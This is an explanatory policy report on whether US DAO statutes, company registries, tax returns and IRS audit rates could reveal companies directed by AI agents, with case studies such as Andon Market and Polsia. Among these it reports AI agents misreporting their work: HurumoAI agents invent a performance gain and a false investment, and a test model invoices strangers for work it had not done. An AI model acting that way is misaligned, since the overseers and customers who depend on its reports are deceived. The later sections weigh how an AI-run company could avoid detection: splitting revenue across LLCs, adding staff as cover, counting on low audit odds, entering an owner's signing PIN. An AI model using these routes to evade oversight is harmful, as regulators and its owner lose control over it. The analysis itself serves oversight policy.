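Ownership registers record who owns or controls a company. Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah also keep some information on how certain companies make decisions, because their legislators wrote laws for businesses that run partly on software. If any US company registry could be used to distinguish an AI-directed company from an ordinary one, it would probably be in one of these states.

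### Smart contracts and DAOs

A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions copied across many computers so that no single one can change it unnoticed. For instance, a smart contract might hold a club's money and pay a supplier once 60 percent of the members have voted for the payment.

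A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that runs on smart contracts. Its members usually vote with digital tokens on how to spend the group's money or change its code. People normally make the decisions, despite the word "autonomous". *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation* (Nord, 2023), a memo for Wyoming legislators, describes a DAO as an entity that its investors manage together, without a central authority.

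Many DAOs never register as companies. Their votes are public, but it can be hard to tell who cast them. As HSF Kramer's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* (2022) explains, US law usually treats an unregistered organization as a general partnership, so a token holder in the United States might have to pay all of its debts. Vermont created a company form for blockchain businesses in 2018, and Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah followed with laws for DAOs. All four states offer members limited liability if the organization registers.

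### What the three laws require

Wyoming treats a DAO as a special kind of LLC. The Wyoming Legislature's 2021 law, the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, required the company's articles to state that it was a DAO and its name to include "DAO" or "LAO". The founder could also declare the company "algorithmically managed", which meant that the smart contract would manage it unless the articles or operating agreement provided otherwise.

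That option lasted less than a year. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), the members manage the company, either alone or together with the smart contracts. The articles must establish how they do so and to what extent management is algorithmic. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-109* shows the same management rule in force in 2026.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 852* of 2022 closely resembles the first version of Wyoming's law and lets a founder put a smart contract in charge of a company, an option Wyoming has dropped. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 48-250-108* shows that the option was still available in 2026.

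The Utah Legislature's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act*, which took effect in January 2024, created a separate kind of entity. The DAO must submit evidence that its governance is decentralized, meaning that decision-making is "distributed among multiple persons", but the act doesn't require a statement about algorithmic management.

| | Wyoming | Tennessee | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about management | How the members manage, and how far management is algorithmic | Optional choice between members and smart contract; members by default | Evidence that multiple persons share the decisions |
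| Access to the software | Public web or contract address for any smart contract that directly runs the company | Similar, but a published white paper also counts | Code open to public review, with a security check |
| Must the software be changeable? | Yes, all smart contracts | Only if a smart contract is the manager | No explicit rule; restructured code must meet the formation requirements again |
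| People named | An organizer signs; no owner or manager need appear | At least one member signs; no manager need appear | An individual organizer, who can have their name hidden from the public, and an individual legal representative |
| Main events that dissolve it | No natural person in control; all members gone; a year without action; no software address within 30 days | A year without action; no lawful purpose; members' vote | None of its own; Utah's ordinary LLC law fills the gap |

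Wyoming's rules would defeat Bayern's constructions more directly than ordinary LLC law does. If the founder of a DAO LLC withdrew and left it with no members, the company would have to dissolve. Two DAO LLCs that owned each other would each have a member, but no natural person would control them, and that is also a ground for dissolution. As with Bayern's robot-owned house, someone first has to find out that one of these events has happened. Any interested party can then go to court, and a judge who confirms the event must dissolve the company.

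Wyoming's rule applies to a company that no human could direct, so it probably wouldn't cover the shop owner who signs whatever her AI puts in front of her. The amendments don't define control, but she can still overrule the AI or replace it, even though she has stopped directing the company herself.

The rule that dissolves a company only after a year without action is even less of a threat to her, because an AI that ordered stock every morning would never trigger it. Yet Wyoming legislators wanted to stop companies run entirely by code from harming consumers once no person was in control, according to *Driving Innovation* (2022), a post on the law blog The Race to the Bottom.

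Utah's test looks harder to pass, because a single AI making every decision is presumably not "multiple persons". But a company could formally pass if several token holders all followed the same AI's advice. An AI with ten wallets might also look like ten members, because it is hard to tell who holds the tokens. Utah's legal representative is a real individual, but one who handles tasks that a blockchain can't, such as signing papers, and need not make any business decisions.

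### What a stranger could learn from a Wyoming filing

Suppose the shop owner registers her business in Wyoming as Corner Shop DAO LLC. The original form, in the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Limited Liability Company Instructions* (2021), covers the company's name, registered agent, postal and office addresses, and the public identifier of any smart contract that runs the company. An organizer signs the form and gives a contact person, a telephone number and an email address. The form has no line for a member or manager, and the organizer need not be a member, so the owner's name might not appear on it.

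The 2021 form also had two optional boxes, "Member managed" and "Algorithmically managed". The Race to the Bottom reports that in March 2022 the state replaced them with a blank space for the founder to explain how, and to what extent, code will manage the company. The shop owner might write that the members approve all purchases and a smart contract then pays the suppliers. That would be accurate even if she approved every purchase without looking at it.

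The software address reveals more. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) defines it as a public address that identifies a smart contract, such as a web link or the contract's location on a blockchain. If the blockchain is open, a stranger could use the address to see when the contract paid out, how much, and to which wallets, which is more than outsiders can usually see of an ordinary LLC's finances.

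The code itself may be less helpful. The Race to the Bottom argues that most people can't read it, and that the law didn't guarantee that the link would lead to source code, the version programmers write. The 2023 definition doesn't either. In Tennessee the link could lead to just a white paper, a document in which founders describe their project.

A programmer who understood every line of the smart contract might learn only that it pays any bill approved by a certain wallet. The blockchain would show the same approval whether the owner gave it or an AI used her digital key. Approvals made within seconds of a bill's arrival at four in the morning would suggest automation, but a simple script that approves every invoice under $500 would leave the same pattern.

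### Whether an AI agent counts as an algorithm

The legislators seem to have meant "algorithmically managed" to describe companies run by smart contracts, although the phrase sounds broad enough to include an AI agent built on a language model. The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations*, the official summary of the 2021 bill, describes companies managed "through smart contracts executed by computers". Since 2022 Wyoming's definition of a smart contract has referred to code that relies on a blockchain. Tennessee's definition requires a program that runs on a distributed ledger, and Utah's requires "predefined instructions" on a blockchain that anyone may use.

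A language model doesn't fit these definitions well. It normally runs on ordinary servers, and nobody lists in advance the conditions under which it will pick one supplier over another. It could send its choices to a smart contract, which would move the money. The company's filing would identify the smart contract but wouldn't have to mention the model.

Wyoming's wording is somewhat ambiguous, because the amendments don't define "algorithmically" and the definition of a smart contract still includes automated transactions under another state law. On a broad reading, a founder whose AI chose the suppliers would have to disclose this in the articles, and amend them if they became false. A narrow reading, which wouldn't require this disclosure, seems more likely because the law lets only members and smart contracts manage the company. A founder could still voluntarily disclose that an AI makes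 the decisions.

Legal scholars have used a wider category. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, Reyes (2021) discusses businesses "operated entirely through computer code". She starts from Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 story of the Personless Corporation, a fictional widget maker that buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status would hardly change, since it could still enforce its contracts and property rights. Reyes writes that blockchain and machine learning now make companies close to this one possible. But she argues that the law should fit the way each system is built and used, which counts against assuming that rules for smart contracts will suit AI agents.

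*How to Count AIs* (2026) treats the Wyoming and Tennessee laws as groundwork for a national register of A-corps, the AI-run companies that Arbel describes. It calls the conceptual step from those laws "modest" and says that A-corps need not use a blockchain and probably shouldn't. Operating without one would suit language models much better, but outsiders would lose the public payment record, which is the most informative part of a Wyoming filing. Delaware's draft law is also written for AI management, whereas the three existing laws only come close to providing for it.

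*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes Ailve DAO, a proposed system in which an AI agent manages proposals and voting and can pay out funds. In Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025), students consider making an AI the managing member of a Wyoming DAO LLC. They think this would require the law to recognise the AI as a person. Under their plan, the blockchain would record every decision, and the AI could act only if a majority of members approved.

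Humans would be supervising the students' company if those members understood what they were approving and sometimes refused. *Slaying the Dragon* warns that people who trust an agent too much may fail to notice when circumstances change. Their approvals would still appear on the blockchain, where a reader could easily mistake them for supervision.

### How many companies have registered, and who checks them

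The best available counts are about four years old. In July 2022 HSF Kramer found 466 registrations in Wyoming, 49 in Vermont and fewer than five in Tennessee, but could not tell how many were active DAOs. The Race to the Bottom put Wyoming's total at about 500 that October. None of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming by that July, although *The Feasibility of MBSs as Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2025) names CityDAO and GoKey DAO among those that did register there. American CryptoFed, Wyoming's first DAO LLC, also tried to register its tokens with the federal securities regulator, which meant disclosing far more.

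These totals don't show how many founders chose algorithmic management. A newer Wyoming count wouldn't include every DAO registered there either, because the state added a separate nonprofit form in 2024. Fortune (2024) describes that form as an attempt to fit DAOs into existing financial regulation.

Wyoming's known checks are clerical. The secretary of state must dissolve a DAO LLC that doesn't supply its software address within 30 days, and the office told legislators that its system rejects an ordinary LLC with "DAO" in its name. The Race to the Bottom claims that many of Wyoming's DAO LLCs do not comply with the law, but gives no figures.

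Utah had a more ambitious plan. According to Nord, members of a state task force said they would spend the rest of 2023 working with the company registry on technology to check smart contracts when DAOs applied. The Utah Legislature (2023) had let the registry decide how to check whether applicants met the requirements. The Utah Legislature's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act Amendments* (2024) then clarified that the registry files a DAO's certificate and does not issue one, which suggests that its role is more to record DAOs than to inspect them.

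It is unclear whether Utah ever used the technology, and no published case is known in which any of the three states compared a company's declaration with how it was run. Even a good check of the code at registration would miss an AI that took control a year later. Utah's annual report wouldn't reveal the change either, since it covers little beyond the DAO's name and registered agent.

### Whether recognition brings such companies into the open

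Supporters of these laws can fairly reply that an unregistered DAO is even harder for the authorities to reach, because it may have no address and nobody obliged to accept legal papers. Registration offers a DAO's members limited liability in exchange for some disclosure. Nord reports that Utah's supporters thought their act balanced anonymity and accountability, because it required a "disclosed incorporator" but let other participants stay private. New Hampshire considered a similar bill whose main principle was public transparency.

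The threat of personal liability gives DAOs a reason to accept this exchange. *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* (Blaszczyk, 2024) describes Ooki DAO, an unregistered organization that a US financial regulator sued. The regulator alleged that the DAO's founders had expected its structure to keep the law from reaching them. In June 2023 a federal court in California ruled against the DAO by default.

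This is a good argument for businesses that would otherwise never register, but a much weaker one for the shop owner, who would otherwise form an ordinary LLC. Blaszczyk argues that an ordinary LLC is already the most permissive form available and that the DAO versions are stricter, so founders have little reason to choose them. LoPucki predicted that states would compete for DAOs by lowering their standards, but Blaszczyk replies that there is little left to lower. Either way, an owner can hand her business to software without declaring it.

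The Wyoming Secretary of State told applicants in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021) that human members or managers run a standard LLC, while a DAO may be managed algorithmically. People do usually run standard LLCs, but ordinary LLC law doesn't clearly require it. A standard LLC's operating agreement can delegate decisions to software, as Bayern showed, and the agreement stays private.

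Privacy concerns also seem to deter founders. Sutton writes in *The Wyoming DAO LLC* that his company-formation firm had set up no DAO LLCs because clients did not want strangers reading their internal rules on a blockchain. This is one firm's experience, but it is consistent with the low registration numbers. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would have at least as much reason to choose an ordinary LLC.

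Wyoming has shown that a registry can require a company to state how far an algorithm manages it, though at present only companies that have chosen to call themselves DAOs have to do so. If every LLC had to answer a similar question that clearly covered AI agents, an owner who willingly let an AI run her company would at least have to disclose the AI or make a false statement.

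## Companies with almost no staff that authorities already accept

An AI-directed company could have money coming in at all hours, nobody on its payroll, and outside firms or software doing all the work. A great many lawful businesses already look like this, so these features alone would be unlikely to attract an official's attention.

### Businesses without employees

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) reports that 30.4 million US businesses had no paid employees in 2023, with combined receipts of $1.8 trillion. The count of these businesses, called nonemployers, covers those that are subject to federal income tax and took in at least $1,000 in the year, or $1 in construction. Only 21.6 percent of US businesses had employees, down from 24.6 percent in 2012.

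Most nonemployers are small, with receipts averaging about $59,000. Taxi and limousine services alone added nearly 122,000 nonemployers in 2023. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Statistics Shed Light on Self-Employment by Sector and State* (2025), most are self-employed people running small unincorporated businesses. Many have presumably never formed a company, so the group most comparable to an AI-directed LLC is smaller than the full 30.4 million.

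Businesses with no staff and more than $1 million in receipts are much rarer. The bureau's overview of the 2023 data doesn't include a count, but nonemployers' receipts totaled $1.8 trillion, so at most 1.8 million of them, or about 6 percent, could have taken in $1 million each. The true number must be far lower, because the other 28 million had receipts too.

The number of these companies seems to be growing quickly. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání* reports that, according to an analysis by the payments company Stripe, the number of one-person firms with annual revenue above $1 million had doubled in two years, and the number above $10 million had nearly tripled.

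### Companies run by contract

Some companies have no staff because a contract settles nearly everything they do. A bank that wants to raise money from its mortgages can sell them to a securitization vehicle, a trust or company that exists only to hold them and typically has no employees. The vehicle pays for the mortgages by selling bonds. A separate firm, the servicer, collects the homeowners' payments each month, and a trustee passes the money to bondholders in an order fixed at the start.

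The vehicle may barely have an owner either. In an "orphan" structure, a professional trustee holds its shares, often for a charity, so that the vehicle is legally separate from the bank. A services firm supplies the directors, who may sit on the boards of many similar companies. On paper this looks much like the hired directors and shareholders that worried LoPucki, but lenders and regulators are used to it.

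Authorities accept a vehicle with no staff partly because its contracts leave very little to decide. A company whose AI chose new products and suppliers every week would be quite different. But both would have a headcount of zero, so an official would have to look at what the company did, or read its contracts, to tell them apart.

Most US mutual funds also have no employees of their own, and an outside adviser picks the investments under a contract that the fund's directors review. A holding company may do nothing except own shares in other companies, and a landlord's LLC may own one building and pay a property manager to look after it. The Census Bureau's nonemployer count generally leaves out funds, trusts and holding companies, so most of these are in addition to the 30.4 million it counts.

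Automated trading firms come closer to letting software run the business. Their programs decide what to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and no person approves each order. In 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital, a US trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Such firms employ people to write the programs, limit the risks and shut the programs down, so they can still be human-supervised companies. But a bank that saw thousands of trades no person had individually approved could explain them as ordinary automated trading.

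### One-person companies with large revenues

Polsia sells an AI service for starting and running businesses. Its founder, Ben Broca, told Garfinkle (2026, *The one-person unicorn*) that he was its only employee, and he had posted that its revenue run rate was $4.5 million. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so it can be much higher than what a young company has earned. Garfinkle was sceptical of such claims. According to Mint's *The rise of million-dollar companies with just one employee*, by July Polsia had 10,000 paying customers and was on track for $10 million in revenue in 2026.

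Polsia is private and doesn't have to publish accounts, so outsiders can't easily check these figures. AI tools answer Broca's emails, help write and fix code, deal with customers and grant refunds. He uses an outside law firm and another company for infrastructure. But Broca says he likes making whatever decisions he wants on his own, and Exame's *Unipessoas milionárias* (2026) also describes him as the decision-maker. If that is right, Polsia is a human-supervised company with no payroll beyond its founder.

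The evidence for Base44, a service that builds apps from written instructions, is somewhat better. Exame reports that Maor Shlomo, who founded Base44, worked almost alone for much of its early history and left the coding to AI for months. Wix, a publicly traded company, bought Base44 in 2025 for more than $80 million.

A hit product can also bring in money suddenly. GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* reports that the game *Slotbound* grossed about $1.33 million in its first week on sale in November 2026, according to a post by its developer that included a screenshot of the earnings. The developer used AI throughout, especially for coding, but says most of the work was designing, testing and rebuilding the game. A bank might well ask about the sudden deposits, and the developer could explain them as game sales.

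### The companies that Polsia hosts

Polsia's customers are a better test than Polsia itself, because Polsia offers to run their businesses. A customer supplies an idea, and the AI builds a product, fixes bugs, answers the business's customers and buys advertising. Broca says the AI works every night and then emails the customer about what it has done and plans to do next. Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* gives the price as $50 a month plus 20 percent of the hosted company's revenue.

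The figures for hosted companies come mainly from Polsia. *Polsia*, Broca's launch post on Product Hunt, claimed more than 500 companies "all on autopilot". *What Is a Company When No One Works There?*, an opinion piece by Priede, puts the number above 1,100. *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, a newsletter by henrythe9th, gives a later figure of more than 5,900. He got much of his information from Polsia's own AI agent, which would not confirm his calculation of Polsia's revenue. It is also unclear how many of these "companies" are legal entities rather than a website and an idea. Priede notes that a person still has to register the business and open its bank account.

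None of these sources shows what the hosted companies earn, and Polsia's own revenue is a poor guide. If 10,000 customers each paid $50 a month for a year, their payments would make up $6 million of the projected $10 million. If the other $4 million all came from Polsia's 20 percent share of their sales, the customers' businesses would have sold $20 million in total, or about $2,000 per customer. This calculation is rough because customers joined during the year and Polsia may charge for other things, but it shows that Polsia could do well while most of the businesses on it sold very little.

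A hosted company is supervised by a human only if its customer reads the nightly email and sometimes overrules the AI. Polsia presumably has a record of which customers have sent instructions.

### HurumoAI and Running Unattended

The journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI to find out how far AI agents could staff a company. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how agents filled jobs such as head of sales, head of human resources and chief technology officer. An agent called Kyle was Ratliff's co-chief executive. Within three months, the company built a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for people who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary.

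Ratliff had to keep prompting the agents, because they generally stopped working otherwise. He estimated that they made up about 10 percent of what they told him. One reported a 40 percent improvement in mobile performance when nobody had done any development work. Ratliff had to check everything, so HurumoAI is a human-supervised company despite its staff list. As of May 2026 it had some users but no revenue. Kyle's claim that it had raised a seven-figure investment was false.

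Running Unattended had much less supervision. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a human set up the accounts, provided a $100 prepaid card and stepped back. An AI called Tally then had 60 days to earn $10,000. It could choose its own products, prices and customers within some rules, such as bans on spam and pretending to be human.

Tally began by selling a $39 guide to running an AI agent. In its second week it compared 27 ideas and switched to visual effects for game developers. Running Unattended's *Week 2* (2026) reports that by 12 October Tally had built two packs of effects, spent none of the $100 and earned nothing. Two people had opened a checkout page and left without paying. Tally forecast between $0 and $500 for the remaining 45 days.

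The owner hadn't replied to Tally's messages since the second day, although he did carry out one request, so by this account Running Unattended is the closest of the three to an AI-directed company. The account comes from Tally itself. Its figures reportedly came from Stripe and Tally's own records, and no outsider has confirmed them, but a promoter would be unlikely to invent two weeks without a sale. With no receipts, the business wouldn't meet the $1,000 threshold for the Census Bureau's count.

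More controlled tests have gone no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven AI models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. One sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers immediately voided them. These were short trials of new businesses, so they don't show that an AI would fail at running an established one.

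Private platforms did notice some of this behaviour. LinkedIn banned the HurumoAI agents' personal profiles under its rules against bots, although Kyle had collected more than 300 connections by then. The games marketplace itch.io blocked Tally's automated browser when it tried to sign up, but a human owner could have opened the account in a few minutes. Email providers cut off the model that later sent the invoices. These platforms were looking for bots and spam, and none of them was checking who ran a company.

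### Whether a combination of traits would stand out

So no single trait would be much use to an official. Tens of millions of businesses have no employees, and many companies pay others to do all their work. Online shops take orders while their owners sleep, and AI agents don't necessarily work around the clock. Most of the agents in the Bottleneck Labs test were idle more than half the time, and one was idle for more than 40 hours straight. Tally's median work session in its second week lasted about four minutes.

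Someone might reply that a combination would be more revealing. A company with high revenue, no payroll and a large computing bill does sound like one that software runs. An official who could see all three might compare them across the businesses in this section:

| Business | Revenue | Employees | Computing bill | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polsia | On track for $10 million in 2026 | None besides the founder | Large enough to lose money on many customers | The founder |
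| *Slotbound* | About $1.33 million in its first week | None reported | Not reported | The developer |
| Running Unattended | $0 after two weeks | None | Not reported | Mostly the AI |
| Seven Bottleneck Labs tests | $0 | None | About $2,800 in total over 72 hours | The AI models |

Polsia is the only company known to have all three traits, and a human makes its decisions. CzechCrunch reports that Broca lost money on many customer accounts until he switched to free Chinese models, and that AI bills at one-person firms can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The businesses where an AI made the decisions had no revenue, so this test would have missed them.

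That could change if AI systems get better at business. A successful AI-directed company might then have all three traits, and searching for those traits would at least narrow the field from tens of millions of businesses to a much smaller group. But if Stripe's figures are right, the number of human-supervised firms in that group is also growing. Authorities would still have to ask each owner how the company makes decisions to tell the two kinds apart.

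A large computing bill also doesn't reliably identify a business run by AI, because a film studio or a firm that sells AI services could have one too. And some AI-run businesses may need very little computing. Tabiji (2026), a travel-planning business that says an AI agent runs all its operations, claims in a press release to spend less than $500 a month on AI. The figure is unverified but plausible for a small business that mostly writes itineraries.

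An AI-directed company that wanted to avoid notice could also change the other traits. It could split its sales among several LLCs, so that none had unusually high revenue, or put a few people on the payroll. It might also employ people simply because it needs them. The AI that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has human employees to serve customers.

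## Andon Market: what a tax return shows about an AI-managed shop

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on 10 April 2026, selling candles, books, games and other gifts. An AI agent called Luna manages it. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, set up the shop to find out how well an AI can run a real business. Its founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a debit card and the goal of making a profit, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

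Luna decides what to stock and how much to charge, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the chief executive. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) says Luna also handles hiring, suppliers and customer relations, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna also found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

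The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop doesn't seem to have been doing much better by September, when Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an SFGATE account of a visit under a headline about the shop having no customers and losing money fast.

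Luna calculated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $247 a day, and two full-time employees at $23 an hour, the middle of the reported range, would cost another $262. If Luna's figure refers to sales, rent and wages would use all of it, leaving nothing to pay for stock such as the candles.

### Who owns the shop and who can overrule Luna

An archived copy of Andon Market's home page describes the shop as "AI-owned" and presents Luna as its owner. Software can't legally own a business, and it isn't publicly clear which legal entity owns the shop. Andon Labs is the obvious candidate, since it arranged the lease and permits and employs the staff, but it could have put the shop into a separate company.

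People seem to make some of the decisions at Andon Market, although Petersson, one of the founders of Andon Labs, describes the company's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). The shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, and bzh.life reports that the startup's team decides personnel matters. If Luna cancels a shift, for instance, people work out what the worker is owed.

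In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it dismissed the worker. It is unclear how closely anyone at Andon Labs reviewed the decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, doubts that the shop has any purpose beyond marketing the startup.

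An AI therefore appears to direct the shop's stock and prices, with at least some human supervision of how the shop treats its staff. People can learn this from the news only because Andon Labs wanted it known.

### A year of tax forms for a similar shop

Andon Market's tax returns are not public, and the shop may not file an income tax return of its own. If it is simply part of Andon Labs, its sales and losses belong in the startup's return, where they would be hard to separate from the rest of the company's business.

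The shop owner who signs whatever her AI gives her is a simpler case. Suppose she has incorporated her shop and is its only shareholder and officer. She pays the same rent as Andon Market and has two full-time employees at $23 an hour, but her sales are much higher, at $400,000 a year. She spends $160,000 on goods, $90,000 on rent, about $103,000 on wages and payroll taxes, $4,000 on a painter and $6,000 on the AI service. The corporation therefore makes a profit of $37,000 and owes $7,770 in federal tax.

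| Filing | What it would contain | Would it change if she made the decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax return, Form 1120 | Sales, cost of goods, rent, wages and profit | Not if she made the same purchases and sales |
| List of other deductions, attached to the return | The $6,000 AI bill, perhaps as "software" | The bill might be smaller, but she might use AI heavily herself |
| Schedule G, on owners | Her name and her 100 percent of the voting stock | No |
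| Officer pay schedule, Form 1125-E | Nothing, because only companies with receipts of $500,000 or more file it | No |
| Payroll forms 941 and W-2 | Two employees, their wages and the tax withheld | Only if she paid herself or a human manager |
| Contractor form 1099-NEC | The painter's name, tax number and $4,000 | No |
| State sales tax return | Total sales, exempt sales and tax due | No |

An AI and a person would probably not buy exactly the same goods, so the amounts on the return would differ somewhat. An official still couldn't learn much from them without a return from the same shop under human management to compare them with, and none exists. The toilet seat covers would be included in the total for cost of goods or supplies, and a human manager could also have typed an extra zero.

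The shop might not file a contractor form at all. A business doesn't file a 1099-NEC for a payment made by card, which the card processor reports instead. If the AI paid the painter with a debit card, the IRS might see the payment only as part of the painter's total card receipts for the year. The AI provider is probably a corporation, and most payments to corporations don't require a 1099 either.

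### Fields that concern a person's work

If the shop's receipts reached $500,000, it would have to file the officer pay schedule, which lists the percentage of time each officer devotes to the business. That figure is probably the closest the corporate return comes to showing who runs the shop. The owner might honestly enter 2 percent, and a reader could wonder who does the rest of the managing. The usual explanation would be a human manager whose salary is included in the wages. She could also enter 100 percent, which would be hard to dispute because she signs documents all day.

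An S corporation is a company whose owners report its profits on their own tax returns. An owner who does substantial work for it is supposed to draw a reasonable salary before taking profits. Some owners pay themselves too little to avoid payroll tax, and the IRS looks for this. If the shop owner does almost nothing, she may be entitled to draw no salary. The shop's return would then show a healthy profit and no officer pay, just as a tax avoider's would. The IRS might well send her a letter, and it would help her case to explain truthfully that software does the work.

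Most people with a one-owner LLC report the business on Schedule C of their personal return instead of filing a corporate return. On Schedule C, they must state whether they "materially participated" in running the business. Owners who answer no usually can't use the shop's losses to reduce the tax on a salary from another job. The answer depends on what the owner does, and the shop owner with two full-time employees would probably have to answer no. But silent owners with human managers also answer no, so the answer wouldn't identify an AI.

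The same rule has an odd result for a business with no staff. One way to participate materially is to do substantially all the work that individuals do in the business, and an AI is not an individual. If an AI runs an online shop and the owner spends ten hours a year approving things, her ten hours may be all the human work there is. She could then answer yes, and her form would match that of an owner who does everything herself.

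### The signature and the audit representative

An officer must sign the corporate return under penalty of perjury, below a declaration that includes the words "I have examined this return". If the shop owner signs without reading it, as is her habit, that statement is false, and it may be the only one in a year of filings that her habit makes false.

The problem is easy to fix, however. The declaration covers the return, not the business decisions behind it, so she could spend half an hour reading the return each spring and sign honestly, even if she had never thought about a purchase. The main criminal provision punishes people who wilfully sign returns they don't believe to be true in every material matter. Prosecutors would have little reason to pursue an accurate return that nobody read. Officers can also sign electronically with a PIN, and if an AI had hers and entered it, the return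 wouldn't show that she hadn't signed it herself.

An LLC with two or more members normally files as a partnership, which brings in another named person. Accounting Today explains that before the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, the IRS had to carry the results of a partnership audit through to each partner's own return. Under the act, a partnership names a representative, who alone deals with the IRS in an audit and whose decisions bind all the partners. If the representative is a company, it must appoint an individual to act for it. The representative must have a US taxpayer number and be able to meet the IRS in person in the United States.

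An AI can't meet these conditions, but a hired accountant can, even one who isn't a partner or manager and doesn't know how the business runs. Bayern's LLC with 1,000 paid members would have to name a representative, because only partnerships with 100 or fewer partners can opt out of the system. The five friends who leave every decision to an AI could opt out and name nobody.

### How often the IRS audits a company

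The IRS rarely examines business returns. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* reports examination rates by tax year, and each year's rate keeps rising until the normal three-year deadline for opening new cases passes. Tax year 2021 is the latest year past that deadline. The IRS had examined 0.4 percent of corporate returns for that year, and about 0.1 percent of returns from S corporations and partnerships.

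If a company has a 0.5 percent chance of being audited each year, its chance of going ten years without an audit is 0.995^10, or about 95 percent. The last column below repeats this calculation with the 2021 rates.

| Type of return | Audited, tax year 2015 | Audited, tax year 2021 | Chance of no audit in ten years at the 2021 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S corporation | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Partnership | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
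| Corporation with assets under $250,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| $250,000 to $1 million | 1.0% | 0.5% | 95.1% |
| $10 million to $50 million | 6.1% | 1.1% | 89.5% |
| $100 million to $250 million | 15.0% | 3.5% | 70.0% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 29.8% | 5.7% | 55.6% |
| $20 billion or more | 71.6% | 35.9% | 1.2% |
| All corporations except S corporations | 1.0% | 0.4% | 96.1% |

This arithmetic assumes that a company's audit risk in one year is independent of its risk in other years, which is not quite right. An audit of one return can lead examiners to the same company's other returns, so audits tend to cluster. At the same average audit rate, clustering means that more companies are never audited. The risk is also higher than average for companies with odd-looking returns and lower for those with dull, accurate ones.

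The effect of company size on audit risk matters most for an AI that saves its profits for its own purposes. Once its corporation held $100 million in assets, the chance of at least one audit in ten years would be about 30 percent at the 2021 rate, compared with 2 percent for the smallest companies. The AI could lower that risk by spreading the money over many companies, though an examiner who audited one might trace payments to the others.

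Low audit rates also hide a single AI-run company better than they hide a large group of them. If AI directed 1,000 small corporations, the IRS would audit about 20 of them at least once in ten years. The IRS would then have a reasonable chance of learning that such businesses existed, if examiners asked how the companies were run and passed on what they heard.

### Fewer auditors since 2025

Audit rates for the next few years may be lower still. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) summarises a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The IRS had 27,217 audit and collection staff at the end of fiscal year 2024, 19,612 a year later and 17,517 by 10 January 2026. Officials paused new audits in the division for small businesses and the self-employed from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended that September. The IRS started 6,709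 partnership audits in fiscal year 2023 and 1,589 in 2025.

Completed corporate audits fell less sharply, from 10,425 in fiscal year 2023 to 7,495 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026). Many of these would have begun before the cuts. But the IRS closed 281 audits of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, more than in either of the two previous years. Accounting Today reports that the inspector general still found the IRS lacked the resources to consider every large partnership return for audit.

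The inspector general expects the effects of the staff cuts to become more apparent over time, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Even if Congress paid for more auditors and the audit rate for the smallest corporations returned to its 2015 level of 0.4 percent, 96 percent of them would still go ten years without an audit.

### How the IRS chooses returns, and what an examiner can ask

The IRS accepts most returns as filed and picks some for audit by methods that include random sampling and computer screening, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. The screening looks for returns that are likely to report the wrong tax. One long-standing tool scores a return by comparing it with earlier returns that examiners checked in detail. The IRS keeps the formulas secret, so it is hard to know how a company with high sales and no wages would score. Such a company claims no wage deduction,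 so an examiner has one fewer deduction to disallow.

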